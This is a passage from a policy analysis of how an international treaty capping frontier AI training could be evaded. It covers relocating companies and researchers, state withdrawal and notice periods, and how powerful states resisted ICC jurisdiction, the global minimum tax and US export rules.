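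Chip supply is the main limit on leaving the treaty's reach. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and they ultimately come from the few factories that would face the closest monitoring under a treaty. China cannot yet replace these chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

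### Companies and staff that move

Manus is the best-documented case of an AI company trying to change its nationality. Its Chinese founders started it in 2022 to build AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after a funding round led by an American investor. In December 2025 Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion, and the sale closed early in 2026.

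Chinese regulators began reviewing the sale in January and barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country in March. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale, although Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that by August Manus was saying it would operate independently again.

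Accounts differ on how much of Manus had left China. *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* (International Business Times UK), citing The New York Times, places the company's development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, which contradicts the report that the core team had moved. According to the article, China based its authority on where those teams had created the technology, regardless of where the company was registered.

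China's claim would have been weak under the usual tests of corporate nationality. Manus had moved its registration and headquarters, and after the sale its ultimate parent was American. Even a treaty that combined all three tests would have classed Manus as a company of Singapore and the United States. China relied instead on the origin of the technology, much as Washington did when it claimed authority over licensed pipeline equipment in 1982. China could enforce its claim because two of the founders were in the country.

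The Manus case is weak evidence about frontier developers, because the company built its product largely on other companies' models and had no giant training clusters to leave behind. Beijing also wanted to keep the technology, not to restrain training. Still, the case shows that a determined home state can act against a company after its registration has moved. It has probably also deterred other companies from moving. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders will now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

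To deal with such moves, a treaty could treat a developer as a party's company for several years after it leaves, or require a developer to get the party's approval before moving its model weights and research staff abroad. The approval rule would be easier to enforce, because the party would act while the people and computers were still on its territory.

A large developer would find the move much harder than Manus did. It would need tens of thousands of chips in the new country, power for them, and investors willing to pay for both. International Business Times UK reports that American investors already need Beijing's approval to put money into the Chinese developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun. A location trigger would still apply to a developer that moved but kept training in its old data centres.

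Staff can leave a treaty's reach more easily than companies can. In 2024 Microsoft asked several hundred of its cloud and AI employees in China to consider moving to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia. In the chip industry, Taiwan's courts delayed a senior engineer, Liang Mong-song, but did not keep his knowledge from his former employer's competitors. He left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2009 and later joined its rival Samsung. TSMC sued, and the courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

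The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes the drafters of the MIRI treaty, worries that because few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful moving to a non-party could make a large difference. It interprets the draft's ban on supporting prohibited research as binding parties' people and companies anywhere in the world. The team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a non-party to hire.

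Barnett thinks regular interviews with researchers could help verify a ban on research, but that researchers who moved to an uncooperative state would undermine the interviews. Because there are few leading researchers, he thinks others would probably notice if several joined a secret programme. This would no longer help if AI systems took over most of the research. Even then, the emigrants would need chips for a frontier training run, so chip supply also limits this way out of the treaty's reach.

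### Withdrawal by the home state

A company can leave one government's jurisdiction by moving. If its home state withdraws from the treaty, the company can stay where it is, and the treaty's limits no longer apply to its government.

Article 127 of the Rome Statute is a useful model because it separates past conduct from future conduct. A state may leave the International Criminal Court by writing to the UN Secretary-General, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later unless the state names a later date. The state still has the obligations that arose while it was a party. It must keep cooperating with investigations that began before the withdrawal took effect, and the court may continue with any matter already "under consideration" by then.

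The case of Rodrigo Duterte tested that wording. In February 2018 the court's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of killings in the Philippines' "war on drugs", which Duterte led as president. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal the next month and ceased to be a party in March 2019. Judges authorised a full investigation only in September 2021 and limited it to alleged crimes committed while the country was still a party. Police arrested Duterte in Manila in March 2025, six years after the withdrawal took effect, and the government sent him to The Hague.

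His lawyers argued that the court had lost jurisdiction because no investigation was open when the Philippines left. In October 2025 the judges rejected this, holding that the preliminary examination was enough to bring the matter under consideration. The timing left less room for dispute in Burundi's case, because the judges authorised an investigation there in October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect.

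A training treaty with the same clause could still punish a company for an illegal run that began before its government left, but it could not stop a run that began the day after. The Duterte case also depended on a new Philippine president, who had fallen out with the Duterte family and chose to hand Rodrigo Duterte over. If the United States or China left a training treaty to let its companies train, its government would have no such motive to hand anyone over.

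#### How long should the notice be?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months. He considers a state outside the treaty that was well behind the parties but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begun to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the limit before that state can overtake them, so he argues that their notice period should be no longer than construction takes.

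Finke takes his building times from Epoch AI's data. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12. He uses the shorter time to be safe. The four-month build is presumably the first Colossus site in Memphis, which xAI says it completed in 122 days. xAI started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power. A builder that had to wait for a grid connection would take longer.

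The result depends on the threshold, as Finke partly acknowledges. He assumes a limit roughly equal to what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. A run at MIRI's cap would fit in an existing building, so construction time would be close to zero and, by the same reasoning, there would be almost no notice period.

His argument also addresses only the danger that an outsider catches up. The other parties need protection against the state that leaves, too, and a longer notice period would protect them better. The United States already has the data centres for many frontier runs, so it could prepare the data and code during the four months and start training on the day its notice expired. Four months would give China little time to respond, except by leaving as well.

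| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, whose withdrawal many states do not recognise |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, on missile defences | 6 months | United States |
| Rome Statute | 12 months | Burundi and the Philippines |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months | United States, twice |
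| MIRI draft | 12 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, on warships | 2 years | Japan |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft uses the 12 months differently. A state that leaves must help disable its monitored chip clusters during that time, and it remains exposed to sabotage or attack if it then tries to build superintelligence. A state that complied would leave without the means to train, but a government that withdraws in order to train is unlikely to disable its own data centres first.

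Drafters could instead leave out any right to withdraw. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that says nothing about withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke would prefer no exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Otherwise he thinks the clause is worth having, because governments are more likely to join a treaty they can leave, and a government with no lawful exit may break the rules.

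Even without a withdrawal clause, a state might claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks an outsider's progress towards the frontier is a likely ground for this claim. The claim would be weak, since Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating this treaty would foresee that one.

### What a combined trigger would close

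Suppose a treaty covers a training run if a substantial part of the computing takes place on a party's territory, or if the developer is registered there, is headquartered there or has its ultimate parent there. A developer would have to cut all of these links to escape the treaty. In the invented example, with B and C as parties, moving the computing from C to D would not be enough, because the parent in B would still have to stop the run.

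| Exit | What slows it most | Effect of a combined trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | Finding a host with enough chips | Closed while the home state is a party |
| Diverted chips | Chip supply | Covered in law if the host or home state is a party, but hard to detect |
| Moving the company | Staff, capital and existing data centres | Closed until the company, its parent and its computing are all outside |
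| Moving staff | Access to chips in the new country | Open, unless parties also bind their citizens abroad |
| Withdrawal by the home state | The notice period | Mostly open if the developer trains at home |

The combination works best against training abroad, the way out that companies have used most. If China joined, the treaty would still cover Moonshot's training runs in Europe, Malaysia or anywhere else, even if the host country had not joined.

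If the United States withdrew, the treaty would lose all its links to American developers that train at home, because their headquarters, parent companies and chips are all in that country. The remaining parties would cover only the runs that American companies placed abroad. They would keep more leverage if China withdrew, because Chinese developers rent chips in other countries. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Host states that remained in the treaty could block Chinese training runs on those chips.

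That leverage could shrink as the American remote-access rule pushes Chinese developers towards chips at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, and Chinese developers move their training to China, the country could leave a treaty's reach almost as completely as the United States could.

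## How powerful states respond when a treaty reaches their nationals without consent

A government that dislikes a treaty can stay out or withdraw, but it can also press the parties to stop applying the treaty to its people and companies, even when the parties have a good legal case. The longest record of such pressure concerns the International Criminal Court, whose jurisdiction over Americans the United States has opposed since 1998.

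### The legal dispute

The American objection starts from the rule that a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. In a summary from President Trump's first term, the White House argued that the Rome Statute cannot take away American rights without American consent. It added that more than 70 other countries, with two thirds of the world's people, had also not joined. China and Russia affirmed the same general rule in a joint declaration of May 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

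Defenders of the court accept the rule but reply that a party only lends the court its own power to try foreigners. In their view, when the court investigates an American for a crime in Afghanistan, which is a party, the United States acquires no new duty. American practice gives this argument some support. In 1989 a jury in Washington convicted Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, of taking hostages on a Jordanian airliner. Prosecutors charged him under an American law that implements an international convention on hostage-taking, which Lebanon had not joined at the time.

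Critics of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states have stronger arguments than the general rule that treaties do not bind states without their consent. If Afghanistan prosecutes an American, the United States can negotiate with the Afghan government, but it has no vote when the court's 125 member states elect its judges. Trying a minister for a bombing campaign also comes close to judging the government that ordered it, and international courts do not normally judge states that have not consented. Defenders answer that the court decides only whether an individual is guilty.

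Another argument is about whether a host state can pass on jurisdiction it has agreed not to exercise. Under a 2014 security agreement, Afghanistan left jurisdiction over American troops on its soil to the United States. Critics say Afghanistan had surrendered this power and so could not pass it on. Defenders say it still had the power and had only promised not to use it.

The defenders have the stronger case for ordinary crimes on a party's territory, but the argument about official acts is less settled. That argument would seldom help an AI developer, because a private company's training run is not an act of state unless a government commissions it. The argument about prior agreements could matter more. If C had promised A in an investment agreement not to interfere with A's data centres, C would have to break one of its two promises after joining the treaty. Drafters should require states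 to disclose such agreements before they ratify.

### The American campaign from 2002 to 2021

Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in 2002, soon after the Rome Statute entered into force. The act, which critics call the Hague Invasion Act, bars most cooperation with the International Criminal Court and lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free any American the court detains. It also cut military aid to the court's members, with exceptions for NATO states, some other allies, and governments that promised not to hand over Americans.

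The United States obtained those promises through separate agreements with more than 100 governments, many of them members of the court. The agreements rely on Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, which bars the court from asking a state to surrender a suspect if doing so would breach certain agreements with another country. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not signed. Congress repealed the aid penalty in 2008, after American commanders complained that they were losing contacts abroad because of it.

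This made arrests less likely without changing the court's jurisdiction, which hurt the court almost as much as losing jurisdiction would have. A government opposed to a training treaty could likewise leave the text unchanged and ask each host state to promise to keep inspectors out of American-run data centres.

In March 2020 appeals judges at the International Criminal Court authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged torture by American soldiers and CIA officers. The Trump administration responded that September with sanctions on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague. President Biden lifted them in April 2021. Five months later the new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give American conduct a lower priority. He cited limited resources, so it is uncertain how much American pressure contributed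 to his decision.

Accounts conflict on whether the ICC's investigation into American personnel is still open. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the court has closed it. World Israel News' *Guatemala pushing US, Israeli-backed plan to restrict ICC* (2026) still lists ending it among Washington's demands.

The United States has not consistently applied its objection to the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over nationals of states that haven't joined it. In 2023, the Biden administration gave the court evidence of Russian war crimes, according to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). Like the United States, Russia is not a party to the court's treaty, and it had not consented to the case.

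### Sanctions on the whole court

The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the alleged deportation of Ukrainian children. In November 2024 it issued warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza. Russia and Israel are not parties to the court's treaty, so the judges based jurisdiction on where the alleged crimes took place. Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction before it joined in 2025, and Palestine had joined in 2015.

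President Trump authorised new sanctions against the International Criminal Court (ICC) in February 2025. By that December they covered 11 judges and prosecutors, according to Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the two most recently sanctioned judges of helping to pursue Israelis "without Israel's consent". By August 2026 the list included nine of the court's 18 judges, among them its Japanese president, Tomoko Akane. Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026) reports that, because of the sanctions, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards and Amazon's Alexa stopped responding to her.

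On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. For 180 days, until 7 April 2027, it allowed transactions needed to keep the court running, to give the members time to offer a solution. The sanctions affect more than American companies. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that foreign banks may also stop serving the court because they could otherwise lose access to the American banking system.

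Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has prepared for sanctions by replacing Microsoft products with open-source software and paying part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance. Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money. Japan, the court's largest contributor, paid its annual contribution early, and eight American allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, issued a joint statement supporting the court.

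Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) lists seven governments that decided within a year to withdraw from the court: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero and Tajikistan. It does not attribute all of these decisions to American pressure. Tajikistan gave notice after failing for a second time to arrest Putin during a visit.

The United States wants the International Criminal Court's powers to cover only nationals of member states, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, Reuters reporting carried by Arab News. In terms of the triggers for a training treaty, the court would keep jurisdiction based on nationality but lose jurisdiction based on territory. Diplomats told Reuters that members were unlikely to agree to blanket immunity for nationals of non-parties. One idea under discussion would exempt soldiers on international missions.

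Some proposals reportedly go further. World Israel News describes a paper, attributed to Guatemala, that could require the court to get permission from a suspect's own country even for crimes on a member's territory. Guatemala denies submitting a text to limit the court's jurisdiction. ABC Color's *Países Bajos alerta de 4 meses “cruciales” para proteger a la CPI* (2026) repeats a claim by the Dutch group The Rights Forum that the Netherlands was negotiating similar limits. The Dutch foreign minister did not comment on the claim but said that no solution may undermine the Rome Statute. Members expected to set up a group on 7 December to begin talks with the United States, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Hà Lan* (2026). Two thirds of members would have to approve any amendment, and Infokava puts the earliest possible vote in December 2027.

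On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump jointly declared that state consent is of "paramount importance" and that the court and "other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction (Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration (IBTimes UK, *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin*). Even so, an AI inspectorate with power over developers from non-party states could easily count as a similar body, and the home states of nearly all frontier developers endorsed that wording.

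The International Criminal Court has not withdrawn its warrants for Putin, Netanyahu or Gallant. In December 2025 its judges rejected an Israeli attempt to block the Gaza investigation. But Mongolia hosted Putin in 2024 and Hungary hosted Netanyahu in 2025 without arresting them, though both countries were members of the court. The court has never tried an American, Russian or Chinese citizen.

### The narrower rule for aggression

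The great powers already have most of the protection they want from prosecution for the crime of aggression, in which a country's leaders plan or wage an illegal war. Article 15 bis(5) of the Rome Statute bars the International Criminal Court from prosecuting aggression by a non-party's nationals or on its territory unless the Security Council refers the situation, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto a referral. The court can therefore pursue Russians for war crimes in Ukraine but not for deciding to invade.

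Members agreed to this exclusion at a conference in Kampala in 2010, along with a right for any member to opt out. The court has been able to act on aggression since July 2018, but as of July 2025 it had opened no investigation into it.

In April 2025, Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed removing the exclusion. Their amendment would give the court jurisdiction if either the state where the conduct took place or the suspect's state had accepted the aggression rules. That would largely match the rule for the other crimes the court can try.

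Members debated the proposal in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. *A Historic Chance Missed* (Bardelle, 2025) reports that Germany spoke for 34 supporters and that many African and Latin American states backed the change separately. France, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand led the opposition and wanted to wait until two thirds of the members had ratified the Kampala rules. Only 49 of 125 had done so, and at the average pace since 2010 the remaining 35 ratifications would take about 11 years.

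The United States and China also objected, although neither could vote. The United States sent the members a threatening statement before the session. China argued that only the Security Council may determine that a state has committed aggression, which would let China veto the decision.

The supporters needed 84 votes. With more than 20 members absent, they could lose the votes of only about 20 members present, and many governments did not want to abandon their practice of deciding by consensus. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' resolution, *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), postponed the amendment to a special session in 2029, with a meeting in 2027 to assess progress.

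Opponents defended the existing rules as a balance struck in Kampala and confirmed in 2017. Bardelle suspects that some wanted to protect their own leaders. His organisation campaigned for the amendment, so his account of their motives deserves some caution, but their other conduct supports it. Britain, France and Canada have backed a special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine, which relies on Ukraine's jurisdiction over its own territory. They evidently accept such a trial of Russians, but were less willing to accept a permanent rule that might apply to their own prime ministers.

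A training treaty that copied Article 15 bis(5) would exempt American and Chinese developers wherever they trained, as long as their governments did not join. Of the eleven leading developers, it could then cover only Mistral with any certainty. If C were the only party in the invented example, it could not apply the treaty to A's company even when the company trained at a data centre in C.

### The minimum tax and American companies

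The global minimum tax is closer to AI regulation than a criminal court is, because it applies to companies. Its aim is that large multinational groups pay at least 15% in each country where they operate. If a group pays less somewhere, other governments may collect the difference, in three ways:

- A domestic top-up tax lets a country collect the difference on profits made on its own territory.
- The income inclusion rule lets the parent company's country collect it on profits made abroad.
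- The undertaxed profits rule lets countries with other subsidiaries collect whatever remains.

Suppose an American group pays 12% tax on $1 billion of profits in the United States. Ignoring some deductions, the undertaxed profits rule would let countries where the group has subsidiaries collect another $30 million, bringing the rate to the 15% minimum, even if the United States never adopted the tax. The rule's designers wanted this effect because it removed a country's advantage from staying out of the tax.

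The US government regarded the undertaxed profits rule as an extraterritorial tax. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* describes the dispute. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax project. In May, members of Congress proposed section 899, a retaliatory tax on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". In June, the other G7 governments agreed in principle to exempt American corporate groups, and the administration then asked Congress to drop section 899.

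The wider group of governments behind the tax accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026. Once the countries concerned write it into their law, an American-headed group can choose to owe nothing under the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule, on its domestic or foreign profits. The official reason is that existing American tax law is strong enough. The United States had won the exemption in less than a year, and no other country had qualified by the start of 2026.

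According to Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*, domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups wherever a country has adopted them. Ireland, for example, can still tax an American company's Irish profits up to the minimum rate. The other governments gave up only their claims over profits made outside their borders.

That distinction matters for a run split between countries. If C limits computing in its own data centre, its rule resembles a domestic top-up tax. If C fines the company for computing that took place in D, its rule looks more like the one the Americans defeated. If C forbids the use of chips on its territory for any run whose total computing exceeds the cap, its rule falls somewhere between the two, because C punishes only local conduct but counts computing done in D. Such a rule would probably survive longer if the penalty depended on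 C's share of the computing.

### The Affiliates Rule

Powerful states also meet resistance when they impose the rules. At the end of September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export blacklists to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS would add stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would fall under the rule. Control without ownership would not be enough. The rule was meant to stop listed companies, many of them Chinese, from buying through subsidiaries.

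The rule lasted about six weeks. Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics and get mostly from China.

The rule did not return on schedule in November 2026. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the two governments had agreed in September to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, and BIS extended the suspension to the same date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, which will take effect again unless the agency acts.

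The United States gave up the ownership test in exchange for minerals it needed from China, so China didn't have to show that the test was unlawful. A treaty would make such a trade harder, because one party cannot lawfully suspend its duties to all the others for minerals, although it could still stop enforcing those duties while denying that it had done so.

### What is different about a training run

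C is less exposed than the court in one respect. The court relies on other countries to arrest its suspects and on banks and software suppliers to operate. C can stop a run in its own data centre with only its own police and control of the power supply, and a foreign government cannot undo that by closing a judge's bank account.

In another respect, C is more exposed than the court, which has never depended on the United States for anything as hard to replace as chips. The United States can refuse to replace the chips in C's data centre, and BIS has already shown that it will attach conditions to chips abroad. If C stopped an American company's training run, Washington could deny export licences to every data centre in C. C would then lose computing capacity as its chips aged, and would probably lose customers much sooner.

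The stakes also differ. A government will do a great deal to keep its soldiers and ministers out of prison, but an American developer turned away by C can usually train at home, so Washington might not think the case worth a serious dispute. The tax exemption is a reason not to rely on that, because American officials threatened close allies over company profits alone. China would have more reason than the United States to object, since several Chinese developers depend on chips they rent abroad.

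A treaty on training would probably also have fewer committed defenders. Governments that supported the court in October were defending the punishment of genocide and war crimes. A cap on computing would be new, and some of the same governments hope to attract data centres. Britain, France, Canada and Japan would be natural members of a treaty without the United States and China. They defended the court against sanctions but had opposed widening its jurisdiction the year before.

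To limit its exposure to such sanctions, an international inspectorate should keep its money in central banks and avoid depending on one country's software. Drafters could also leave penalties to national regulators, so that no single institution would be an easy target. Sanctioning C's energy ministry would be a more serious diplomatic step than sanctioning a court, although the threat of section 899 shows that Washington will also pressure governments directly.

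### Has any such rule held?

From January 2012 the European Union required airlines to hold emission permits for flights to and from its airports, covering the whole flight, including the parts over other countries and the open sea. The EU's highest court had ruled a few weeks earlier that this was lawful. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the American government do the same. By the end of 2012 the EU had paused the requirement for long-distance flights despite the ruling, and the scheme has since applied mainly to flights within Europe.

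The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets standards for seafarers' pay, rest and living quarters, has met less resistance. Members must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than ships from parties, so inspectors in Rotterdam can check an American ship even though the United States never ratified the convention. The United States did not retaliate. When the convention entered into force in 2013, the US Coast Guard began offering American ships voluntary certificates of compliance to help them avoid delays in foreign ports.

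| Rule | Did it cover conduct outside the territory of the state or members applying it? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court, crimes on members' territory | No | In force, but under heavy sanctions |
| Minimum tax, domestic top-up | No | Still applies to American groups |
| Minimum tax, the other two rules | Yes | American groups exempt |
| EU charge on whole flights | Yes | Narrowed mainly to flights within Europe |
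| Maritime Labour Convention, port inspections | No | In force |
| Affiliates Rule | Yes | Suspended |
| American controls on chip sales to China | Yes | In force since 2022, with changes |

Most of the rules that held were territorial. American chip controls are one of two exceptions. They cover sales by foreign companies, yet they have outlasted Chinese opposition because the United States has great influence over a product that China cannot yet make well enough itself. The remote-access rule even took effect on the day the three presidents met in Shenzhen. Few other governments could sustain such a rule, and none could sustain one on chips against American opposition.

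The court's rule is as territorial as a port inspection, yet it has provoked the harshest response of all. A shipowner can comply at modest cost and keep trading, while a prime minister facing a warrant has no comparable option. A licence requirement for training in C would be closer to the port inspection if it let the company keep training below the cap. A ban that threatened a developer's most important model, or a prison sentence for its chief executive, would be closer to the warrant.
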